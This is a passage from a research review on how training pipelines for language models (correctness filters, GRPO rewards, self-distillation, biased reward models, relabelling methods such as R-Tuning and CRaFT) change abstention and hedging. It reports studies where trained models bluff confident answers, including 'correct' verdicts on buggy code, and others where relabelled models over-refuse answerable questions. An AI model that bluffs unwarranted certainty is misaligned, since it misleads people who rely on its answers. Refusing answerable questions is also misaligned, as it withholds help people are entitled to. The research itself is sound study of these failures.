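Precision and recall help reconcile the two results at 14B. Under the abstention prompt, recall fell from 59.5% to 49.9% while precision rose from 85.6% to 92.3%. Under the normal prompt, recall rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. Inviting the model to abstain raised F1 by 16 points before training but by only 4 afterwards. The trained model abstained more readily without the invitation, and the invitation had less effect on it. Song and colleagues put the invitation on every question, so part of the fall they measured may have occurred because the model became less responsive to that instruction. The reward in their runs would encourage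 this, because abstaining earned nothing during training.

### Correct solutions that did no harm

The fine-tuning stage counts against the claim that filtered data destroys abstention. The data contained only correct solutions to answerable problems, with no examples of "I don't know", yet F1 under the normal prompt rose by 6 to 15 points. To control for the volume of data, Li and colleagues also trained a version on 79,836 filtered solutions, more than eight times as many rows. After reinforcement learning, this version scored higher than the standard pipeline for all four models under both prompts. At 14B, it reached 72.4 under the abstention prompt and 64.4 under the normal one, both above the untrained model.

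This evidence is limited. The solutions came from a much stronger teacher, so the students may have learned to read questions carefully as well as to do the mathematics. A model trained on its own filtered samples has no such teacher. The models also received different amounts of reinforcement learning, the stage that lowers abstention. Li and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its mathematics score, and in one 4B comparison they used step 20 for the model with the larger dataset and step 166 for the standard pipeline.

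The improvement also didn't carry over to every kind of question. Li and colleagues tested the 4B models on 458 questions with retrieved documents, some of which contradicted one another with no way to decide between them. The right response to those questions was to abstain. The untrained model abstained on 42.1% of them, the standard pipeline's model on 31.6%, and the model with eight times the fine-tuning data on only 17.9%. The untrained model also abstained on many answerable questions, so some of its abstentions were indiscriminate. Even so, the same checkpoints rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

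Li and colleagues proposed adding a stage before the mathematics training, in which the model sees two solutions to a problem and learns to judge which is more trustworthy. Unlike a correctness filter, this stage makes use of failed attempts. At 14B, it raised the final F1 to 73.4 and 66.4 under the two prompts, and the mathematics average to 69.4%, from 67.2% for the standard pipeline. It also reduced the 3B model's loss during reinforcement learning from 14.9 points to 4.9. The fairest comparison is with the 79,836 correct solutions, and the advantage over those is only one or two points at 14B. At 4B, the correct solutions did better on abstention under both prompts. Comparing solutions may help, but a large number of correct solutions gave most of the same benefit.

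They also tried the alternative of fine-tuning on unanswerable problems, using Song and colleagues' dataset. They prompted the teacher to abstain where appropriate, kept the 23,056 solutions that ended in an abstention, and added 56,780 answerable ones. F1 rose under both prompts, but the 14B model then abstained on 46.2% of all questions under the normal prompt, compared with 26.1% for their own method. Its accuracy on answerable questions was also 8.5 points lower under the normal prompt and 15.9 points lower under the abstention prompt. The experiment doesn't replicate the 10% reinforcement-learning mix, because it used fine-tuning with about 29% unanswerable data. It does measure over-refusal outside mathematics, which Song and colleagues' accuracy tests couldn't detect.

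### Rival explanations

Training on verified answers changes several things at once, and any of them could reduce "I don't know" answers even if the filter contributes little.

The simplest explanation is that the training data contain no unanswerable questions, so the model never has cause to practise abstaining. Song and colleagues' training mixes seem to support this, but they both added unanswerable problems and rewarded abstaining on them. Separating the two effects would require adding the problems without rewarding abstention. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning results count against the strong form of the explanation, since abstention rose with no unanswerable questions in the data. In *AbstentionBench*, which follows a Llama 3.1 base model through the stages of an open recipe called Tülu, fine-tuning instead lowered abstention, with a sharp drop in recall on questions with missing information.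 Fine-tuning can apparently raise or lower abstention, and the content and source of the examples probably matter more than whether a verifier has checked them.

Answer templates are another possible cause. In both studies, the model had to finish with an answer in a box, and in ordinary training every rewarded box contained a number or an expression, so a model could learn to fill the box whatever its reasoning had concluded. Song and colleagues' measure would detect this, because it counted a response as an answer if it explained why the problem had no solution but then put something other than an abstention in the box. Li and colleagues searched the box for a long list of abstaining phrases and, if they found none, had a second model read the full response. This may partly explain their smaller losses, though the models and training stages also differed.

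Longer reasoning could also be responsible. Reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to favour long derivations, which give the model more places to slip in an assumption, as with the 18 numbers on the blackboard. *AbstentionBench* reports that reasoning raised accuracy and lowered abstention in s1, an open model that reasons at length. But the models that Song and colleagues trained on the 10% mix also reasoned before answering, and three of them abstained on most unanswerable questions. Long reasoning therefore doesn't prevent abstention, although it may encourage bluffing in a model that has no incentive to abstain. None of these experiments varied the length of reasoning while holding the reward fixed.

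Another possibility is more general, and the evidence for it comes from a different kind of task. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could check, or answer "correct", which the reward paid for without checking. On a buggy function, "correct" was a bluff. Under a simplified model of GRPO, they derived that a training step makes the model more honest on buggy functions only if

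(success rate × pay for a valid failing input) ÷ pay for "correct" > 1 + κ

where κ is the push that comes from functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it there makes it more likely on buggy functions as well. Their experiments showed the effect. In runs just above the threshold, the models' honesty on code fell nearly to zero before it recovered, while in the one run that left out the correct functions, it rose from the start.

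In these runs, training on questions where a confident answer is right measurably changed behaviour on questions where it is wrong. The 100-question pool could not settle whether this happens. These runs rewarded bluffing, however, whereas an ordinary binary reward gives nothing for a guess on a question the model cannot answer correctly. Still, GRPO applies no training pressure on such questions that could counteract even a weak spillover from training on other questions.

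Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models on logic puzzles, rewarding only answers with a valid proof, and honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. The honest answer in these puzzles had its own proof, which a program could check. "I don't know" has no such proof, so a checker that rewards only proven answers can never reward it.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to run the same pipeline with and without the correctness filter and measure abstention in both resulting models. Such a study would need the same starting model, the same questions, and training sets of equal size. In the 100-question pool, a random draw of 456 samples would contain about 84 abstentions, while the 456 correct samples contain none. Comparing the two models' abstention rates on new questions, some unknown to the model and some unanswerable, would then show how much of the loss comes from the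 filter. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples and compares the effects of deleting, upweighting or rewriting them. Its review of earlier work describes the way abstention changes during realistic fine-tuning as underexplored.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison changes only the reward. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL allows a ternary reward, and their binary-reward baselines almost never abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports results for separate TruthRL models trained with +1 for correct answers, −1 for wrong ones, and a different reward for abstaining in each run. When abstaining also earned −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, made little additional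 difference.

GRPO's reward rescaling may explain why such a small change had such a large effect. In a group of eight responses to a hopeless question, four wrong and four abstaining, every advantage is zero if both kinds earn −1. If abstaining instead earns −0.9, the average is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are the same. In such groups, any gap in favor of abstaining produces these advantages, regardless of its size.

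These runs give fairly clean evidence that scoring abstentions the same as errors keeps a model answering nearly everything, whereas a slightly different score would not. They don't show that the binary reward removed the starting model's abstentions, because a model that rarely abstained to begin with would give the same result. The findings also may not carry over to filtering fine-tuning data, which has no equivalent of the push that GRPO gives through its reward.

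### Several rounds of self-training

Researchers have run repeated self-training many times, but they mainly measured whether the model improves or deteriorates. No published experiment appears to track abstention from round to round, so the earlier table's assumption that abstention halves each round remains untested.

Shafayat and colleagues, who used the majority answer as the reference, also ran the same reinforcement learning with true reference answers as a control. On the problem set where majority voting peaked and then collapsed, the control kept improving gradually, so the collapse came from the unreliable reward and not from repetition itself. At the moment of collapse, the reward jumped while accuracy fell, and the model's output distribution moved sharply away from the original model's. The model now wrote a stretch of nearly random text before each stock answer. A pipeline with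 a sound verifier would not reward such answers.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested a much cruder loop. They had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write a billion tokens of text, continued pre-training on that text, and repeated the process for three rounds. When the models wrote without a prompt, the average score over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the 7B model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the 13B model. Selecting the text by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a model finds it, did not improve on the starting model. Training the 7B model on a billion tokens from a real corpus raised its average to 60.6, so the training settings did not cause the declines.

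They conclude that self-training succeeds elsewhere because people design the pipelines and bring in outside information, such as a verifier with reference answers. Their loop had no questions, answer key or correctness filter, so it doesn't tell us how a filter affects abstention. Over the three rounds, the 7B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, fell from 29.0 to 26.0. A model that loses facts has more questions it can't answer, and so more occasions to say "I don't know", but the benchmarks recorded only whether its answers were right.

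## What happens to hedged answers

Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer can pass a verifier if it is correct. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a typical verifier for mathematics, which takes the contents of the answer box, looks for an exact match with the reference answer, and then tests for mathematical equivalence. Doubt expressed outside the box does not affect the result.

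The correctness filter is therefore a less obvious suspect when hedges disappear, although it can still thin them out.

### What a correctness filter keeps

Suppose that, in the earlier pool of 100 questions, the model hedges 10% of its answers to known questions, 50% of its answers to partly known ones and 80% of its answers to unknown ones, whether or not the answer is right. These rates are invented, like the others in the pool.

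| Answers | Share that carry a hedge |
|---|---|
| All 652 answers | 30% |
| The 456 correct answers | 18% |
| One correct answer per question, chosen at random | 25% |

The share of hedged answers falls because the filter removes every answer to the unknown questions, where the model hedged most. Half of the kept answers to a partly known question are still hedged. A successor that imitated the data perfectly would hedge on the training questions as often as the original model did.

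The loss is larger if the model also hedges its wrong answers to a question more often than its right ones, and it grows with that difference. For example, six of the eight wrong years in the 16 responses about Sophie Germain might be hedged, but only one of the four correct years. The filter keeps only the four correct responses, so the hedged share of answers would fall from 58% to 25%. Under GRPO, the advantages would add up to about −1.7 for the hedged answers and +4.0 for the plain ones, so training would discourage hedging.

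Models' hedges carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with prompts that asked for a statement of certainty or for step-by-step reasoning. On average, 20% of responses contained a phrase of certainty and 14% a phrase of doubt. Answers with a phrase of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with a phrase of doubt 32% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Applied to 100 such responses, a correctness filter would keep about 11 of the 20 certain ones and 4 or 5 of the 14 doubtful ones, raising the ratio of certain to doubtful responses from 1.4 to about 2.4. The models date from 2023, and the figures pool many questions, so they don't show how much of the accuracy gap exists between answers to the same question.

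Losing hedges matters because readers act on them. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on the AI when the opening expressed certainty or was a plain "The answer is", and about 90% chose to look up the answer when the opening expressed doubt. Deleting the hedge from a wrong answer may therefore mislead readers about as much as adding "I'm certain" to it.

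### Scorers trained on human preferences

Many pipelines also use a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. The model gives any response a numerical score, which developers use as the reward in reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several samples, or to filter training data. A reward model scores the whole response, including any hedge, unlike a verifier that checks only the final answer.

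Zhou and colleagues examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference data to find the source of overconfidence. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor and found that the human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

A later test shows how strongly current reward models have absorbed this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", and compared the scores. They argue that a sound reward model should never break this order:

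correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a direct wrong answer usually scored above the same wrong answer with a hedge. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on one set. More seriously, in 15 of the 20 combinations a direct wrong answer usually scored above a hedged correct one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6 percentage points on average.

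| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beat a direct one, across the four sets | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | The same loss after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

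DeBERTa, the oldest model, lost the least accuracy, but it was already no better than chance on ordinary school mathematics answers. The Skywork model built on Llama led a public ranking of reward models at the time, so the bias isn't limited to weak models.

The Skywork Llama reward model scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form in 93 to 100% of cases when it ranked the answers correctly, and in 87 to 100% of cases when it ranked them wrongly. These results don't fit the defence that reward models penalise hedges only when they rank the answers correctly, where doubt would be out of place.

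This has a large effect on a pipeline that runs a verifier first and then keeps the highest-scoring correct response to each question. In the pool, choosing at random among the correct responses to each question left 25% of the training examples hedged. If the reward model always scores a direct answer above a hedged one, a hedged answer is kept only when every correct response to the question is hedged, and the share falls to about 6%.

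Fein and colleagues tested only one hedging phrase, at the start of short, formulaic answers, so a hedge that comes with an explanation might score better. They also measured only the reward models' scores and did not train a language model against those models.

### Correcting the scorer

Fein and colleagues also proposed a remedy that doesn't require retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its activation, from which a final layer computes the score. They averaged the activations of many hedged answers and those of the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *p* that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component from every new activation before the final layer computed the score:

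corrected activation = activation − (p · activation) × p

The accuracy loss from hedging almost disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. In all 20 combinations, the corrected reward model still tended to score the direct form higher when it could pick out the correct answer, and in 18 of the 20 it tended to score the hedged form higher when it couldn't. The blanket penalty on hedging seems to have been hiding this more sensible preference.

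The correction also carried over to ordinary requests. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench2 in which it changed the reward model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate on a scale of 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each response expressed. The average rating was 2.40 for responses chosen before the correction and 3.29 for those chosen after it.

A related correction was less reliable. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the answers and measured whether the reward models favoured high confidence when they had picked the right answer. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the best reward model scored 0.35. Removing the directions for the three labels raised one Skywork model's score from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered the scores of the two Llama-based models from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10. A reward model can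 evidently use the same direction for bias and for real information, so a developer would have to tune the correction for each model.

### Teachers that see the answer

Kim and colleagues studied SDPO, which, like Sick and colleagues' method, trains a student model to match a copy of itself that sees the solution. They chose SDPO because it made models' mathematical reasoning shorter and worse. They trace the decline in quality to a loss of expressed doubt.

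These results concern doubt expressed in the middle of the reasoning, where a model writes "wait" or "perhaps I made a miscalculation" and rechecks a step. A response can contain many such remarks and still state its final answer without hedging, so the results are only indirect evidence about hedged answers.

Kim and colleagues measured expressions of doubt by counting ten words, which they call epistemic tokens: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To help choose the words, they had GPT-5 extract every passage of doubt, and the word that signalled it, from 9,600 solutions written by eight reasoning models. The count is crude, since "check" can be a plain instruction, but they confirmed the main comparison by having a language model count expressions of doubt directly.

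They first gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. These problems are close to the partly known questions in the pool. They varied what the model saw alongside each problem. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Average score | Length in tokens | Epistemic tokens | Epistemic tokens per 1,000 |
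|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Shorter responses explain much of the fall in expressed doubt but not all of it, since the rate per 1,000 tokens also dropped by two thirds. The model also became more certain internally. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and is zero when only one is possible. It averaged 0.385 without the solution and 0.218 with it.

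A teacher that has the solution can reasonably sound sure of it, but it is a problem when training teaches a student without the solution to write the same way. Kim and colleagues found that the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities differed most at expressions of doubt, from 1.9 times the average gap for "Wait" to 6.8 times for "Hmm". Training that closes these gaps therefore affects those words most.

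They then compared this self-distillation with GRPO, which here rewarded verified answers and used no teacher.

| Token entropy | Before training | After GRPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 7B | 0.378 | 0.401 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.099 |

By GPT-5.4's count, responses contained an average of 21.4 expressions of doubt before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. In these runs, rewarding verified answers increased the doubt expressed in the reasoning. But the pattern depends on where a model starts. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on began with more epistemic tokens than the distilled model, and both methods reduced them, self-distillation by more. The self-distillation runs used ten times GRPO's learning rate, but lowering it only delayed the decline.

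Another of their experiments holds the correctness filter fixed. They built two sets of 800 correct responses. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with the full solution in view. They then fine-tuned the distilled 7B model on each set. Training on the unaided set is essentially rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided correct responses | Trained on correct responses written with the solution in view |
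|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Both sets would pass any verifier, so correctness can't explain the difference. The comparison shows that a model can learn from its own correct answers without much harm, and that the harm appeared when the solution was included. It measures accuracy, not how much doubt each successor expressed.

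To test whether the missing doubt contributed to the poor results, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, capping the advantage at −0.5 wherever one appeared, even if the final answer was right. The model wrote shorter responses and solved fewer problems, though the decline was smaller than under self-distillation. One of their examples shows how a loss of doubt can lead to errors. A contest problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three read down add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in the top row must add up to 8 and that each column's two digits must add up to 9. It then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The GRPO model, which repeatedly rechecked its work, applied both conditions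 and got 45.

Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. It raised the number of epistemic tokens per response from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and the student's accuracy still fell substantially. Letting the teacher change along with the student made the results worse, probably because each more confident student produced a more confident teacher.

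The Self-Taught Reasoner's hints also show the model a correct answer. They may reduce expressions of doubt only modestly, since seeing a solution without its reasoning reduced the epistemic tokens by only about 12%. The tokens fell sharply when the model could copy a complete line of reasoning.

### A filter that ignored correctness

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 cases with their correct diagnoses and had it explain each one, telling it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to write the same explanations from the case descriptions alone.

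The teacher's explanations often included sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", and the student learned to produce similar ones. In a third of its test responses, it stated a "ground truth" that it had no access to, and 89% of those statements were wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore used a simple text filter to delete these phrases and the diagnoses they named from the explanations, then trained a second student on the filtered text.

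| Average per response | Teacher, without the diagnosis | Student, unfiltered text | Student, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.09 | 4.53 | 2.12 |
| Self-corrections | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Confident assertions | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 15.5% | 17.2% | 19.6% |

The filter cut expressed uncertainty to about half the level of either the teacher or the unfiltered student, although it dropped no cases and never checked whether an answer was right. Singh and colleagues suggest that the leaked labels had led the model to write extra argument weighing the supposed truth against the evidence, and that this argument disappeared with the labels. If so, some of the lost hedging was unnecessary. But the filtered student was wrong on four cases out of five, about as often as the teacher, so it still had plenty of reason to hedge.

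The unfiltered student learned from explanations written with knowledge of the answer, yet it expressed slightly more doubt than the teacher did without that knowledge. So seeing the answer doesn't always make the text confident. The teacher was told to hold back the diagnosis, which may explain this, as may the subject matter. Singh and colleagues trained each student only once, so some of the gap between students could be chance, although a halving is a large difference to arise that way. In a before-and-after comparison of a real pipeline, a loss of hedging caused by routine text cleaning could easily be mistaken for an effect of the correctness filter.

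### One response per question

Many distillation pipelines keep only one response per question. Cui and Pei (2026) prove in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that this can narrow the range of responses a student model gives.

An idealised case shows why. Suppose the teacher hedges its answer to some question with probability q. If the student sees one response and can fit each question separately, with nothing carried over from similar questions, it learns to give that response every time. All the teacher's variation on the question is gone. With k responses, the student learns the frequencies in the sample, and the variation that survives on average is

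q × (1 − q) × (1 − 1/k)

where q × (1 − q) is the teacher's own. Two responses preserve half of it, and five preserve 80%.

However, a narrower student doesn't necessarily hedge less overall. If the teacher hedges 30% of its answers and training uses one sampled response per question, about 30% of those responses will be hedged. A student that only reproduced them would always hedge on some questions and never on others, depending on which response was sampled, but its overall rate would stay about the same. A real student also learns from similar questions, which should bring its rate on each question back towards the teacher's.

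Experimental results are mixed. Cui and Pei distilled ten small students from GPT-2, an early language model, on biomedical questions, and the students' responses varied noticeably less than the teacher's. In another experiment, 20 students shared the same starting weights and training responses, and each student's responses varied very slightly more than the teacher's. Both experiments measured variation in the overall meaning of responses and did not count hedges. GPT-2 is also far weaker than the models in current pipelines.

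Using five responses per question instead of one roughly doubled the match between the student's variation and the teacher's, from 0.07 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still a weak match. Yuan and colleagues' version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps many distinct correct responses to a question, so it should lose less variation than Li and colleagues' pipeline, in which the teacher wrote one solution per problem. Yet the fine-tuning stage of Li and colleagues' pipeline raised abstention scores under the normal prompt.

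## Relabelling failed questions as "I don't know"

The correctness filter drops every question that has no correct sample, and those are mostly the questions on which the model should abstain. With relabelling, the developer keeps these questions in the training data and sets their target to "I don't know". In the earlier pool of 100 questions, the filtered data fitted "always answer" just as well as "answer when you have some idea", but the relabelled data don't fit "always answer".

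### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) attributes much hallucination to ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer. The paper's procedure has four steps.

1. The pre-trained model answers each training question once.
2. A program compares the answer with the reference. Questions with a match go into a "certain" set and all others into an "uncertain" set.
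3. The researchers rewrite the targets. Each one keeps the reference answer and adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
4. They fine-tune the model on these targets in a single pass.

The main version of R-Tuning teaches something close to a hedged answer. Only a variant in the appendix relabels the questions, replacing the answers to uncertain ones with one of 16 phrases such as "It is impossible to know". Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because the variant discards reference answers and trains the model to give either an answer or its doubt, but not both. Later researchers mostly used the variant.

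The tests used three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The main version was scored by average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident about are correct. On this measure, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was from 51.9 to 68.9, for the 13B model on MMLU, but six of the ten gains were smaller than one point.

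The relabelling variant abstained on 98% to nearly 100% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, compared with 1% to 35% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model that abstained on everything would score 100% on these sets, so the results on answerable questions matter more. The last column below is calculated from the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on them.

| Test questions from the training subjects | Untuned model, correct | Ordinary fine-tuning, correct | Relabelling, correct / wrong / abstained |
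|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 13B | 41.5% | 66.5% | 38.3% / 5.7% / 56.0% |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.4% | 43.0% | 24.4% / 18.1% / 57.5% |
| MMLU, 7B | 26.8% | 33.3% | 4.4% / 5.1% / 90.4% |

After tuning, the 7B model answered fewer than one MMLU question in ten. On the questions it abstained on, the untuned model had been right about 25% of the time, which is what random guessing gives on a four-option test. The equivalent figure for the 13B model was 31%. Most of the correct answers lost on MMLU were probably lucky guesses.

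On ParaRel, which has no options to guess from, relabelling left accuracy about three points below that of the untuned model and 28 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the same model from 41.5% to 66.5%. Some of that rise may come from the model learning the answer format. Either way, the untuned model failed many questions that it could have answered after a little training, and relabelling trained it to abstain on them instead.

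### Relabelling the 100-question pool

The number of misplaced "I don't know" targets depends on the test for failure. The table shows the results of three tests on the pool, with abstentions counted as failed attempts.

| The target becomes "I don't know" if | 50 known questions | 30 partly known | 20 unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single attempt fails | 5 | 18 | 20 | 43 |
| fewer than half of 8 samples are correct | 0 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
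| none of 8 samples is correct | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

With one attempt per question, as in R-Tuning, more than half of the new "I don't know" targets are for questions the model can sometimes or usually answer. Five are for questions it gets right nine times out of ten. The strictest test avoids nearly all of these targets, and a pipeline that already draws 8 samples per question can apply it without drawing more.

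The strictest test does badly on multiple-choice questions, though. As in the earlier four-option example, lucky guesses leave only about 7 of the 20 unknown questions with no correct sample. The other 13 or so keep a confident answer as their target. Requiring half the samples to be correct relabels almost all 20, but also 18 of the partly known questions.

Whether that second effect is a mistake is partly a matter of preference. The model gets partly known questions in the pool right and wrong equally often, so if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, answering them scores the same on average as abstaining.

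### A fixed phrase or the model's own words

The developer also has to decide what the new target says. A fixed phrase is the easy choice and suits short factual questions, where there is little to say beyond "I don't know". It can be used even with a model that never abstains unprompted.

The weakness of relabelling is more obvious on long problems. If the target is "I don't know" for every failed problem and a page of reasoning for every solved one, the model has to choose between them at its first token, before attempting the problem. This trains it to judge difficulty by how the question looks, although it may only be able to tell that a problem is too hard by attempting it.

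The alternative is to keep one of the model's own sampled responses that reasons for a while and ends in "I don't know". In the pool, 8 samples on an unknown question almost always include an abstention, so there would be plenty to choose from. Training on such a response lets the model decide at the end of its reasoning, and should disturb its other behaviour less because the model would already write this text.

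If earlier rounds have already trained abstention away, the model will no longer produce abstentions to train on. The developer could then ask for abstentions in the prompt and delete that request from the training example. But checking that the trace ends in "I don't know" would not show whether the reasoning before it was sound, and the model could learn to give up after a plausible paragraph. Li and colleagues did something similar with a teacher's abstaining solutions to unanswerable problems, and their model then abstained far too often, though the cause could equally be the share of such examples rather than their form.

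The relabelling methods discussed below all use a fixed phrase, so they provide no evidence on which form works better.

### Why relabelled models abstain too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of over-refusal in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. In one case they report, relabelling lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.05% to 28.57%. They trace such losses to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

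A static conflict arises when similar questions receive opposite targets. Suppose a model happens to give the right year for Sophie Germain's death but the wrong year for that of an equally obscure mathematician. The model represents the two questions in nearly the same way, but it is trained to answer one with a date and the other with "I don't know".

To measure this, Zhu and colleagues compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent questions in the model's last layer. For every relabelled question, they checked whether any question that kept its answer had a nearly identical vector, with a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.97, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Such matches were common under plain relabelling and much rarer when they also selected questions by certainty, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer, right or wrong.

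One argument is that certainty changes smoothly with the representation while correctness can jump. The derivation is shaky because the probability of the correct answer also changes smoothly with the representation. However, a tiny shift in probabilities can change which answer is most likely, and so whether the model passes. That is enough to produce the conflict when a pass/fail test sets the label.

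Fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, but the training targets stay fixed, which creates a dynamic conflict. To measure the change in what the model can answer, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of it on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly, a step they call rehearsal training, and then retested every question. On MMLU, correctness scores rose for 69% of the questions that had started below one half.

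This figure probably overstates the problem. The MMLU score is the probability the model gives to the correct letter, and any rise counts as an improvement, however small. Only 13% of the questions that started at one half or above improved, so some of the rise may come from training making the probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of 10 sampled answers that are correct, only 12% of the low-scoring questions improved.

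Their remedy, CRaFT, deals with both conflicts by leaving questions out. It discards failed questions whose score rose in rehearsal. It then relabels the remaining failed questions that the model is least certain about, and keeps the passing questions that it is most certain about. The final training set has four "I don't know" targets for every answer.

The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with the abstention share calculated as the remainder. In every row except the first, the test prompt invited the model to say "I don't know".

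| Correct / wrong / abstained (%) | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no invitation to abstain | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0.0 |
| Untuned | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
| Tuned on reference answers only | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 | 21.0 / 48.5 / 30.5 |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
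| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

CRaFT made fewer errors than plain relabelling on MMLU and TriviaQA, but it also gave fewer correct answers. The same happened in seven of the eight combinations of two models and four test sets, which is surprising because CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal. In the eighth, the Natural Questions result in the table, errors and correct answers both increased. CRaFT seems mainly to have made the models more cautious, while losing fewer correct answers for each error avoided than plain relabelling would have.

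How much better depends on the price of an error. Zhu and colleagues combine the figures in a score that simplifies to

score = correct − wrong × (untuned correct ÷ untuned wrong)

The untuned model was right about twice as often as it was wrong on MMLU, so each error there cancels two correct answers in the score. With this penalty, CRaFT scored 34.0 and plain relabelling 20.4. If each error cancelled only one correct answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3, and CRaFT's lead would shrink from 13.6 points to 1.4.

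CRaFT relabels the failed questions on which the model is least certain, so it tends to leave out confident errors, which are the hallucinations that mislead people most.

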